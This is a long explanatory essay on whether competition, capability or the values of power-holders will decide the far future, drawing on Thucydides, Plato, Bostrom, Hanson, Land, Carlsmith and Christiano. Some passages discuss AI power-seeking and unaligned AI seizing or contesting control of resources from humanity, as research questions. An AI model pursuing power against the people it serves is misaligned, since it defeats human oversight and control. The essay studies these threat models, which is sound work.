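# Whether the long-run future is settled by capability or by values

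## What it means for capability or values to settle the future

Writers on the distant future disagree about what will settle it. Some think it depends entirely on who ends up with the most resources and the best technology. Others think it depends on what those winners want. Still others think that good aims are themselves an advantage, so that over a long enough time the winners will tend to be good. The dispute is much older than the technologies now discussed in it, and a fair amount of it persists because people use a few words, especially "power" and "values", in several senses at once.

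Capability is the means to change the world as one wishes, including resources, technology, skill and force. Values are what an agent ultimately wants, whether or not it is good. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines them broadly as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others, so a thief's love of money counts as a value. Moral merit, or goodness, is how good an agent's aims and conduct are, regardless of how successful they are. A locksmith and a burglar who can both open a front door in under a minute have the same capability but different values. A kind neighbour who wants to help but can't pick a lock has the merit without the capability.

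A burglar wants a door open only because there is silver behind it. Philosophers say that the open door has instrumental value for him, as a means, and that whatever he wants for its own sake has final value. A means can become an end, as when a man who starts saving for his old age comes to love the savings themselves.

Suppose parents hire a guard to watch over their children at night. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for their children is the value that directs it, and the children are the thing valued. In most jobs today these three are closely linked, because workers labour largely for their own welfare, but they don't have to be. If a machine replaced the guard and did the job better, the guard would be out of work, but the children would be at least as safe as before. So even if machines come to outdo people at nearly all work, that does not by itself mean human values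 will stop shaping the future. Those values would have to direct the machines' labour, and whether they could is a separate question.

A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and so can do right or wrong, while a moral patient is a being whose welfare matters morally. Most adults are both. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* gives young children as an example of patients who are not agents, because others can benefit or harm them but they cannot yet do wrong. Contests for power take place among agents, but how well the future goes depends largely on how its patients fare, and many of them may have no part in those contests.

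### Four claims about power

"Power decides the future" can mean any of four things, and an argument for one of them often passes for an argument for another.

- Whoever has power shapes the outcome.
- Gaining power does not depend on being good.
- The contest for power works against the good.
- The contest for power favours the good.

It is almost true by definition that the powerful shape the outcome, since power over something is largely the ability to shape it. But power can be spread among many rivals, none of whom gets the result it wants. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen, and offers the spread of farming as a precedent. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered foragers and tended to beat them in fights over territory, even though early farmers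 were worse fed and had more disease. Farming therefore spread through the farmers' power without anyone having chosen a farming world.

The claim that gaining power does not depend on being good can be read in two ways. The weak reading is that bad people sometimes win, which nobody denies. The strong reading is that being good has no effect on the odds of winning, so knowing exactly how good each contender is would not help forecast the winner. Only the strong reading conflicts with the idea that being good makes a contender more or less likely to win.

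Good values are a disadvantage in a contest if concern for others rules out winning moves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the upheavals that very fast progress in AI could bring, gives blackmail as an example. A group that values many human lives, including its own members', cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so the essay expects better tools for blackmail to help reckless and callous groups most, to the extent that extortion brings power at all. In other contests, good values could be an advantage, if fairness and honesty win allies or let large groups work together without constant policing.

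An ordinary office is a good place to see what evidence would tell these apart. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, a study of who moves up into managerial and professional posts, sets out rival predictions about agreeable employees. They get along with others, which may make them look suited to lead a team. They are also trusting and not very competitive, and may give up their own advancement to please people. To decide between the predictions, a researcher would measure character before anyone rises, compare people of similar skill, and count promotions. If the agreeable rise faster, the contest favours them; if they rise more slowly, it works against them; if there is no difference, their agreeableness was beside the point. (Agreeableness is a rough stand-in for goodness, and an office has rules that someone designed. A war between states has far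 fewer.)

Measuring character only after people gain power would spoil the test, because holding power may itself change them. *Cheating at the Top* tries to separate the effect of power from that of dominance, a personality trait that helps people gain power, and finds that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently. This is what we would expect if the contest for power selects people who were already inclined to cheat. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, students who cared about keeping their fair share of benefits used power selfishly, while students who were willing to benefit others did not, which suggests that the holder's values also matter.

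Competition also changes what competitors want. Selection pressure is the tendency of competition to leave more of whatever survives, grows or copies itself best, whether or not anyone intends the result. Heylighen traces the values of living things to it. An animal that spits out a bitter berry because it dislikes the taste avoids a possible poison without needing to know anything about poison. Natural selection removed the animals without that dislike, and what was useful for survival became something the survivors want for its own sake. Assadi thinks the same could happen to civilisations. If competition reshapes what the leading actors value, and they later decide to stop competing and choose a future, they will make that choice with the altered values.

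### Melos and the Republic

In 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and more than three thousand soldiers against Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. In Thucydides' account, in the translation hosted by Fordham University, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice because, they say, "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". They then tell the Melians that anybody as strong as Athens would do the same. This second claim goes further, because if it were true, the values of the powerful would make no difference and capability alone would settle what happens.

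The Athenian envoys would discuss only interest, so the Melians appealed to Athens's own. They said that fairness protects everyone, and that Athens would want that protection if it ever fell. They also said that attacking a neutral city would turn every other neutral city into an enemy. They refused to submit, trusting in the gods and in Sparta. After a siege and some treachery within the town, the Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent five hundred colonists to live there.

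Melos supports the truism and little else. The Athenians won because they had the larger force, and nothing in the episode suggests that they had built it through ruthlessness. The only evidence that anyone in their place would have done the same is the envoys' own claim. Athens lost the war in 404 BC after many of its subject cities had revolted, which a surviving Melian might have seen as vindication, but the failed invasion of Sicily probably contributed more to the defeat.

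In Book I of Plato's *The Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, claims that justice is "nothing else than the interest of the stronger". He says every government makes laws to suit itself and calls obedience to them just. He also claims that the just man always comes off worse. He gets the smaller share when a partnership breaks up, pays more tax on the same income, and in public office neglects his own affairs and annoys his friends by refusing them favours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* interprets these claims as an attempt to debunk justice rather than define it. It says they assume that the goods worth having are wealth and power, and that one person can have more of them only if another has less.

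Socrates uses the example of medicine to question the assumption that one person's gain is another's loss. A doctor who restores one patient's health takes none from anybody else. If the prize is fixed, whatever a scrupulous person declines goes to a rival, but when people can produce more by working together, a reputation for fair dealing can make up for what that person declined.

Socrates' best-known reply to Thrasymachus concerns a band of robbers. He argues that they could not act together if they wronged one another, so their strength must come from some remnant of justice among them. This is a good argument, but it proves less than Socrates wants. The robbers need to be fair only to each other and can go on robbing everyone else, much as Athenian soldiers could keep faith with their comrades while besieging Melos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody finds his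 five arguments against Thrasymachus very satisfying. At the end of Book I of the Republic, Plato has Socrates admit that he knows nothing, because he never settled what justice is.

Thrasymachus also raises the question of whether "good" refers to anything beyond opinion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)*, his position seems to support the view that moral values are socially constructed. That is a form of moral anti-realism, which denies the moral realist's claim that some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks. The four claims about power make sense on either view, because an anti-realist who fears that the contest works against the good can mean good by his own standards, or by most people's. Realism does not guarantee a good outcome. Danaher points out that even if there are eternal moral truths, people's awareness of them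 and attitudes towards them change, and most societies for a very long time ranked women and slaves as morally inferior. But realism does allow that a capable mind might discover what is good much as it discovers other truths, though it might not act on what it learned.

### Why the long run makes a difference

Luck and a head start decide many contests over ten years, but a slight, lasting advantage can outweigh both over thousands of years. If two groups start at equal size and one grows at 2% a year and the other at 2.1%, the faster group makes up about 52% of the total after a century, 73% after a thousand years, and more than 99.99% after ten thousand. No real population could grow at such rates for that long, but the shares depend almost entirely on the gap between the rates, so much slower growth with the same gap would give nearly the same figures. In *Long Views Are Competitive*,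 the economist Robin Hanson applies this point to species, arguing that the longer a species has a persistent disadvantage against a rival, the less likely it is to survive that rival.

A difference in values can produce such an edge without any initial difference in capability. Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that in a society of patient and impatient households, the patient ones would end up owning everything. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a simple model economy in which households cannot borrow. After some finite time, the most patient household owns all the capital. Roughly, its saving lowers the return on capital until it is only just willing to keep its wealth. At that return, less patient households prefer to spend, and they do so until they have nothing left. This kind of patience is not a moral merit, since a patient miser would do as well as a patient philanthropist.

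The result may not hold if new people keep entering the economy without wealth. Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that such an economy may settle in a state where less patient people also hold capital. Even so, the model makes capability and values harder to separate, because what households want determines which of them end up with wealth.

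The recent past may be a poor guide here. Assadi argues that technology has lately changed too fast for selection to finish shaping institutions, because practices that succeed at one stage stop working at the next. If technological change slowed, selection would have longer to act. Capability may also be less likely to last than it seems. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) observes that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, while the one species that has it has created new threats to its own existence. The paper also stresses that the track record is very short, so this is a reason to doubt that capability lasts, but hardly a forecast.

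The future could also be settled by lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions stay in control for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. This is a reply to the many people who expect the effects of anything done now to wash out because history has been in such flux. Rulers so far have died, have been unable to fix their successors' values, and have left behind institutions that drifted from their purposes. New technology could remove those limits, and whoever held power at that point might influence everything afterwards. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that one power would have to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere forever, and that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien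 competitors in roughly a billion years. But a billion years under one set of values would still be a very large part of what anyone cares about when they ask how the future will go.

One view is that competition decides the future, because selection pressure shapes it whatever anyone wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* that this pressure could remove everything people value. A second view is that power is neutral and the values of those who hold it decide the future, because agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain influence (the strategy-stealing assumption). A third view is that goodness has power of its own, because others cooperate with good agents, who therefore tend to prevail, or because capable agents come to see what is worth wanting and so tend to become good.

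## The view that competition decides

People who believe that competition settles the future claim that selection favours whatever values bring their holders more descendants, territory or converts, and that over enough rounds the winners' values come to fit whatever winning requires. They don't have to claim that wicked people win.

### Two bad ends to progress

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything is for the best. On this view, evolution's progress from simple replicators to minds, language and modern medicine is good reason to expect it to continue in a desirable direction, whether it works on genes, ideas or technology.

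The first of Bostrom's two objections is that the climb may have been luck. If life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose before intelligent observers evolved, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken climb, as we do. The climb is therefore no evidence that the odds were good. But this argument applies only to what had to happen for observers to exist. It does not explain away the rise in incomes and life expectancy over the past two hundred years, because people could also have lived through two centuries of stagnation and observed that.

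Bostrom's other objection applies to recent progress too. Even if everything so far was bound to happen, the conditions behind it may not last. He says we have no strong reason to think they will end or that they will continue, and he offers two scenarios to make anyone who feels sure less confident.

In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, people learn to upload a mind by scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill with numbers, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. An upload with accounts to do can rent time on an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own arithmetic skills. It can also rent a language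 module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and runs its affairs. Some uploads still do these things themselves because they enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time the uploads that outsource outcompete them.

The remaining economy could be rich and inventive but made entirely of parts, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares these parts and their combinations to corporations, which can be very complex but which most people assume feel nothing beyond what their employees feel. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans as such, but he worries that there would be nobody among these machines to benefit from the wealth. How bad such a world would be depends on what its minds were like.

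The scenario assumes that splitting minds into separate modules is advantageous. But an arithmetic module might need so much tailoring to fit its language module that the two work best in a package about the size of a human mind. Firms exist for a similar reason. If companies could hire every service on the open market without time or trouble, few would need permanent staff. Bostrom accepts that this could keep minds whole, but sees no compelling reason to expect it, because human-type minds may be the best design only for things built out of neurons.

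In the other scenario, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", beings are still conscious but have lost most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake because the dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but those dispositions may stop helping. The fittest worker of the future might do nothing but intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

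### Why present tastes may not last

People living now are a poor guide to what selection favours, because their dispositions still suit an environment they have left. Bostrom calls this "evolutionary disequilibrium". A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do this. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

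If technology and society were to stop changing, he expects the gap would close. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception, and cultural change could produce these attitudes sooner than genetic change. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and sees large families as a blessing, and whose women have nine children on average.

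Slow human reproduction also holds population growth down for now. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. An upload could make an adult copy of itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads might double in days. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. No economy could keep up with uploads that copied themselves freely, and a state that guaranteed each of them a minimum income would soon go bankrupt.

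Expanding into space would not stop the population from outgrowing its resources. A civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light finds new resources at the surface of a growing sphere, so it adds them at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Between the thousandth year and the two-thousandth, that rate quadruples, while a population that doubles only once a century grows about a thousandfold. Unless something else limits reproduction, population growth continues until most people are too poor to reproduce any faster.

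Robin Hanson (2009) calculates in *This is the Dream Time* that if income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. He concludes that growth must slow down, and that small groups with large families will eventually fill whatever room is left unless strong central controls stop them. Most of our distant descendants will then live near subsistence, as most of our distant ancestors did. Hanson calls the present the "dream time" because it falls in a short period between the two, when people are rich enough to survive their mistakes and so can hold beliefs and values that do nothing for their survival.

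Hanson is much less gloomy about this than Bostrom. He thinks these poor descendants will be basically happy and will look back on us as strange, rich and deluded. One reader commented on the essay that freedom of fertility shouldn't be taken for granted, since whoever is in charge may restrict reproduction wherever it causes trouble. Nearly fifteen years later, Hanson raised a different problem with his essay in *Dreamtime Drift*. He writes that he had seen how far selection pressure and cultural variety had fallen, but had missed how fast cultures were changing from within, and had hardly considered how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. If he is right about the present, values drift when selection is weak, and selection may later act strongly against some of the values that result.

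A more hopeful thought is that art and play might survive because they are useful. Animals and people both make extravagant displays, and biologists explain many of these as signals that are hard to fake, such as the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow and carry. Perhaps future minds would keep writing poetry to prove that they had capacity to spare.

Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Better ways of proving one's qualities may also emerge. Banks already judge loan applicants by their statements rather than their wristwatches, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Finally, plenty of costly display is worth nothing in itself, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth at potlatch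 ceremonies. *This is the Dream Time* suggests a further difficulty. Hanson thinks humans evolved to put more into display when times are good, so if incomes fell back to subsistence, people would probably cut back on display early.

Bostrom uses the term eudaemonic agents, from the Greek word for flourishing, for people who value conscious and enjoyable lives. They could pay for such lives, as people now pay for holidays, but he gives several reasons why their spending might not be enough. More productive rivals could rob them or lobby for laws that gradually take their wealth. Their own values, or their children's, might change. And a million people could all want such lives to exist in the far future, yet contribute nothing because each sees that one contribution makes no noticeable difference.

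Eudaemonic agents could lose without dying out. Their numbers might hold steady indefinitely while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. Bostrom still counts that as a disaster, because others would have used up the matter and sunlight that could have supported far more lives like theirs. He is more hopeful about open conflict than his scenarios suggest. Intelligent agents, unlike plant species competing for the same soil, can form alliances, so the sides in a general war over resources would probably be mixed. Some eudaemonic agents might end up in the winning coalition, and their safety would be guaranteed for good if its members could make permanently binding commitments.

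### A race for the stars

Selection would have the strongest effect where nobody owned anything yet. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send out "seeds" that land at stars or other "oases", grow there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. The colonists want different things, and each colony decides for itself how soon to launch its seeds and how fast they fly.

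If colonists at the very front could more than replace themselves in each generation, some could get ahead by launching a little earlier or sending their seeds a little farther, even if fewer seeds survived. Their descendants would then form the front, and this would continue until each colony only just replaced itself. Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T the time between them, and G the average number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey. At a stable front, colonists maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1. Where that constraint binds, G = 1, however many seeds each colony launches.

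If losses in flight are so heavy that a colony must launch a trillion seeds to get one through, and the chance of destruction per mile is constant, then a million seeds twice as tough would do equally well, and so would a thousand seeds four times as tough. So a colony at the front would put almost everything it had into launching seeds or hardening them. The first colonists' wishes make little difference, as long as they or their descendants vary enough for selection to work on. Hanson concludes that, far from the starting point, selection should make colonists "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and moves on.

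Hanson built the model partly to explain why astronomers see so many apparently untouched stars and dust clouds. Its colonists ignore any resource that cannot support fast growth, which leaves a good deal unused. Slower colonists with quite different values might arrive later and use it, a possibility that Hanson names as perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. How much this matters depends on their speed, because a second wave that set out from the same place at 79% of the speed of the first would have reached only about half the volume.

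Property rights would change the outcome, since colonists race only because arriving first confers ownership. Hanson argued in a March 1998 mailing-list exchange that such rights would be hard to enforce. Without them, colonists travel at the fastest speed they can sustain, so any effective rule would have to slow them down. Catching anyone who broke the rule and got ahead would take a great deal of resources, and the amount would rise roughly exponentially with their lead.

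Hanson was also arguing against astronomers who expected selection to favour peaceful civilisations. He quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing terrible weapons, leaving only those able to live with others in mutual respect to settle the galaxy. Both arguments appeal to selection, and both could be right, because a civilisation might need restraint to survive its first century with nuclear weapons and then lose it during a million years of racing to settle other stars.

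In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) generalises Hanson's idea. Some values drive expansion better than others, so, all else being equal, the civilisations and AIs that control the most resources will tend to hold those values. Someone who values expansion for its own sake will probably spread faster than someone who worries about polluting space. Buhler considers this trivially true, and the interesting question is how strong the effect is.

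The answer depends partly on where selection happens. Within a civilisation, groups with different values compete for influence, and the most expansionist gradually gain more control. Between civilisations, the more expansionist ones end up with more territory. Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to have much more effect, because it leaves more room for selection, unless some set of values is locked in before that competition begins. He also thinks advanced AI could make competition within a civilisation faster and stronger.

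Physics might weaken the effect between civilisations. One commenter on Buhler's essay pointed out that if ships can easily get close to the speed of light, a mildly expansionist civilisation will spread almost as fast as a fanatical one. Buhler raises another doubt, which is that agents with other aims could colonise first and pursue those aims afterwards, as Carl Shulman argued of civilisations that want to fill space with happy people. Buhler finds this more convincing than the hope that advanced civilisations will converge on a moral truth.

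### How small an advantage is enough

Suppose two groups start at the same size and one grows 1% faster per generation. After n generations the faster group is 1.01^n times as large as the slower one, and its share of the total is 1.01^n / (1 + 1.01^n). It holds about 73% after 100 generations and 99% after about 460. At 25 years per generation, 460 human generations take about 11,500 years, roughly the time since people began to farm. For uploads that copied themselves once a day, 460 generations would take about fifteen months.

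The example depends heavily on the assumptions that children keep their parents' values, that the contest lasts for many rounds, and that nobody coordinates to change the growth rates.

A group can lose its growth advantage if its children don't inherit its values. With a 1% advantage, if one in every two hundred children of the faster group grows up with the slower group's values in each generation, and none go the other way, the two groups stay almost exactly equal for ever. If one in a hundred does, the faster group's share shrinks towards zero. Human families lose children to other ways of life at much higher rates than this, so a 1% advantage among human groups could easily disappear. Digital minds might pass on their values more reliably. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could make their copies practically perfect, though learning and enhancement could still change a mind after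 copying. Values could also shift towards those of the faster group, which would speed up its victory.

The number of rounds depends on how the contest works. After ten generations at the same 1% advantage, the faster group would hold only about 52.5%. In Hanson's model, colonists settle space in short hops over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that ships crossing very long distances in a single flight would leave few generations for selection to work on, and the colonists might behave quite differently. But Bostrom points out that agents who can see they are going to lose may change their behavior beforehand. A state that expects more ruthless rivals to overtake it might give up its expensive pleasures straight away.

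A coordinated tax of 1% of the faster group's size or wealth in each generation would cancel its advantage. Bostrom suggests a similar policy of taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that remain whole. He thinks only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy, because any rival without the tax would outgrow the rest.

The case that competition decides the long-run future depends on certain conditions, but that does not make it weak. Those conditions hold better for minds that copy themselves exactly and often than they ever have for people.

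### Growth for its own sake

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than Bostrom or Hanson, because he thinks there was never any other purpose for competition to destroy. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop. Trade pays for industry and industry creates more to trade, so each speeds up the other. Nothing slows them down the way a thermostat, a negative feedback loop, turns down the heating when a room gets too warm. Land concludes that the process serves no purpose outside itself. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and human beings are only its temporary host. In an older passage, quoted in an essay in the journal Triple Ampersand (2025), he calls the history of capitalism an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources.

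Land makes the same argument about minds in *Against Orthogonality*, an essay Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Its defenders accept that almost every final goal gives an agent reason to stay alive, gather resources and become more efficient. They regard these aims, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described as basic drives, as means to the final goal. Land replies that the drives are the only real purposes. He says that nature has never produced a final value except by the overgrowth of an instrumental one, and that looking for purposes outside nature is hopeless.

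Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible, and accepts that love and loyalty may well exist because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But he calls the rest of the argument a statement of faith, since Land cannot know that there are no purposes beyond nature. Pollack adds that if there are none, he is free to choose any goals he likes, including loving his neighbour.

Land's argument also has an internal problem. If means regularly become ends, then the world contains ends other than survival and growth. A mother who would give up her life for her child's does so for the child's sake, not for efficiency, whatever the origin of her feelings. Land's account of where values come from therefore allows for many different final values, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis claims.

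Land has a better argument, that minds devoted to improving their own intelligence will outcompete minds tied to anything else. This is a forecast rather than a discovery about what purposes are, and it needs the same conditions as the compounding example. It also leaves open whether the outcome would be good. Land regards human objections to that outcome as parochial. Bostrom had already answered the idea that fitter agents have a stronger claim to the world's resources. He pointed out that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call the result good.

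### Two kinds of harm

Arguments about competition often conflate two complaints. One is that competition sometimes leaves every party worse off than they could have been. The other is that it sometimes favours some values over others, in which case the parties who hold the favoured values have nothing to complain about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the two in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, and he thinks that *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's well-known essay on destructive competition, does not do so clearly enough.

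Suppose two fleets are approaching a region of 100 stars. If both travel at a moderate pace, each gets 50. If both race, each still reaches 50 but burns 20 of them as fuel and keeps 30. If only one races, it reaches 80, burns 20 and keeps 60, while the slower fleet gets 20. Each fleet does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30 instead of the 50 each would have had at a moderate pace.

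One fleet might want to fill its stars with happy people and the other with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal for an AI. They could still make a deal, because both want stars left over at the end. Arms races work the same way when both sides would rather spend the money on something else. An agreement may be very hard to reach and enforce, but neither side has any reason to want it to fail.

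The second fleet might instead want only to expand and consume as fast as it can. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like" and leaves open whether it is realistic to expect them. This fleet would lose nothing it values by burning stars, so a treaty to slow down would offer it nothing. If it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, a fleet that wanted to live in that galaxy could match its speed only by burning the galaxy too. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because the winning strategy destroys what the other fleet values. How often this would happen depends on the physics of travel and defence in space, and Carlsmith does not claim to be an expert on that.

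Bostrom's scenarios contain both kinds of harm. If everyone would like more leisure but nobody takes it for fear of falling behind, an agreement to work less would benefit them all. An agreement would also benefit the million people who would all like future minds to be conscious and each leave it to the others to make that happen. But some people would happily copy themselves endlessly and give up leisure for good, and they would see an agreement to stop as purely a loss.

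Selection can change what people want, so that a harm they could once have cured by agreement becomes incurable. The first colonists in Hanson's race might all prefer to go slower, and would gain from a treaty if they could enforce one. After thousands of generations, the colonists at the front would be descendants of those who minded racing least. Many of them might want only to race, and very few may be willing to sign a treaty that nearly everyone would have signed at the start. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) therefore argues that the mix of aims among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during one crucial era.

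## The view that power is neutral and its holders' values decide

Competition can favour some values over others only if those values affect how well their holders compete. For many aims the effect may be very small. In his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people to someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy at once while the second expanded unchecked. She would do better to survive, gather resources and defend them, as he does, and use her share to make people happy later. If most people with long-range aims can compete like this, competition won't change the mix of values much. The future will then depend on who starts with influence and what they want.

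### Why power suits almost any aim

Philosophers call something a convergent instrumental goal if it is a useful means to most final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether power is one. He measures an agent's power by the outcomes it can bring about and the probabilities it can give them. If one position leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent whose aims we know nothing about is more likely than not to choose it, because it is never worse and is better for some aims. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because whatever it wants, it can use the extra options to shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

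Tarsney accepts that real choices are rarely so simple. A farmer who sells his land to buy a ship can now trade overseas but can no longer plant wheat, and nobody can say whether he has gained power without knowing what he wants to do. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. He thinks the usefulness of power predicts behaviour better for agents who have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

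Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful to nearly everyone without nearly everyone pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will seize power from humanity, but the distinction matters here too. Power might be equally useful to the kind and the callous, and the callous might still gain more of it because they would go further to get it. So the view that power is neutral needs the stronger claim that people with good aims can gain influence about as fast as anyone else.

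### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano made that claim explicit in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, which has aims people would not endorse, controls the other 1%. He would like to say that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving human purposes, but the AI might have a much better plan for the next billion years than any human does.

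Jessica Taylor had already shown, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, why a better plan might not help. She considers games in which players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players ally against the last. If they know his strategy, each of them can separately play it too, even without understanding why it works. Nothing in the game then distinguishes him from the others, so each player can expect 1% of the prize, which gives the alliance 99% on average.

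The general result follows in the same way. Suppose the smaller side has m players and the larger side has at least k times as many. The larger side forms k blocks of m players, and each block plays the smaller side's strategy. Counting the smaller side, there are k + 1 blocks with equal prospects and only one prize, so the smaller side can expect at most 1/(k + 1) of it. The blocks don't need to coordinate, which helps because a plan shared by 99 groups would be hard to keep secret, and Taylor thinks a small group could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

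The guarantee is weaker when the players do not divide evenly into blocks. Suppose five people with a dollar each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group gives up a dollar, and the smaller group shares the money. If two of the five agree to pick different colours, they finish with at least $2.50 between them whatever the other three do. So the other three, who are three-fifths of the players, cannot be sure of more than half the money, which is the share given by Taylor's formula.

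Taylor's result guarantees nothing to minorities. Suppose everyone names a number from a very long list, and those who name the most popular one share a prize. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on a number chosen at random, the other 49 will almost always get nothing. The result is therefore good news for good values only if the people who hold them start out with most of the power.

Taylor also saw a difficulty in applying her result outside games. How a person should gain resources depends on where he is and what he has. Someone who owns no oil field cannot copy an oil company's strategy exactly. He would have to copy its general method of turning its circumstances into wealth, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do that.

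### From the game to the world

Christiano fills this gap with the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win it a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is power over the future that its holders can decide how to use later, as they can with savings but not with a pyramid. Flexibility matters because people are still working out what they want in the long run, while the AI may have precise goals.

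He begins his case for the assumption with the idea that the long-run outcome depends on which futures are possible and how much influence different preferences have. He expects agents with different preferences eventually to reach an outcome where no further change would benefit them all, because until then they would all have a reason to keep making changes, though he admits that bargaining can fail. Which of these outcomes they reach would depend on how much influence each agent had.

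He then argues that people today can do little to change which futures are possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars. A civilisation that settled space sooner would reach more of them, but present decisions might change the date by only a few decades, and the stars will be there for billions of years. By a rough calculation, a fifty-year delay would lose about one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. So unless people cause their own extinction, they affect the distant future mainly by changing the relative influence of different preferences.

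Much of that influence comes from resources, where copying looks easiest. An AI that works for people can make the same investments as an unaligned AI and give them the profits. Other strategies are harder to copy. If one group does business only with those who share its values, another group can do the same, but it will benefit as much only if its values are at least as common. Political manoeuvres may be harder still, because a parliament's obscure procedures might give one faction an opening that no other faction has. The others could try to set up a fairer parliament, but Christiano is unsure whether even that would restore the balance.

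He concedes that he has no clean argument and lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, he thinks, is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning to give it their own aims, in which case only those who happen to like its aims could benefit from building it. He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, while thinking about each likely failure as a separate risk. He adds that a large majority can also stop the minority from doing harm instead of copying it.

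Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments on the essay that "assumption" was a misleading word for a goal. Dai argued that someone who wants to rely on strategy-stealing has to make it possible, and that if this turned out to be too hard, it might be better to work on something else, such as an agreement between governments. Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption made for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a separate name for the goal.

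### Two civilisations and an empty universe

Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space in 2012, with numbers. He imagined two advanced civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. (Carlsmith, who uses the same label, admits that it biases the discussion.) Shulman pointed out that the Eudaimonians can also keep spreading until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and put off enjoying their resources until then, so the Locusts need not win just because they care only about spreading.

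Both civilisations would use self-replicating probes, much like the seeds in Hanson's model. Each probe would already need a capable AI, detailed star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimates that instructions to start producing happy lives after the race would add about one part in a billion to this data.

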